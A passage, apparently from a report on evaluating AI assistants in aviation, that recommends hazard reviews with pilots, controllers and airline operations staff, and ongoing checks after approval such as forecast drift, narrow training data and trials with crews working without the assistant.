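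The HAIKU teams also held structured hazard reviews with pilots and controllers who had used the prototypes in simulation. For a diversion assistant, the reviewers should include somebody from the airline's operations centre and consider attacks, such as a forged reply from an airport.

SafeTeam's reviews suggest what to keep checking after approval. One air traffic control tool could not detect when its forecasts were getting worse as conditions changed. Another tool, which predicts unstable landing approaches, was trained on A320 flights from a few airlines and might not suit others. Pilots in its focus groups said they usually recognised an unstable approach without help, which is a good reason for every trial to include crews without the assistant. An airline that adopts the diversion assistant should repeat the background comparison on its own routes, and withdraw a standing permission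 if the drafts increasingly differ from its crews' decisions.
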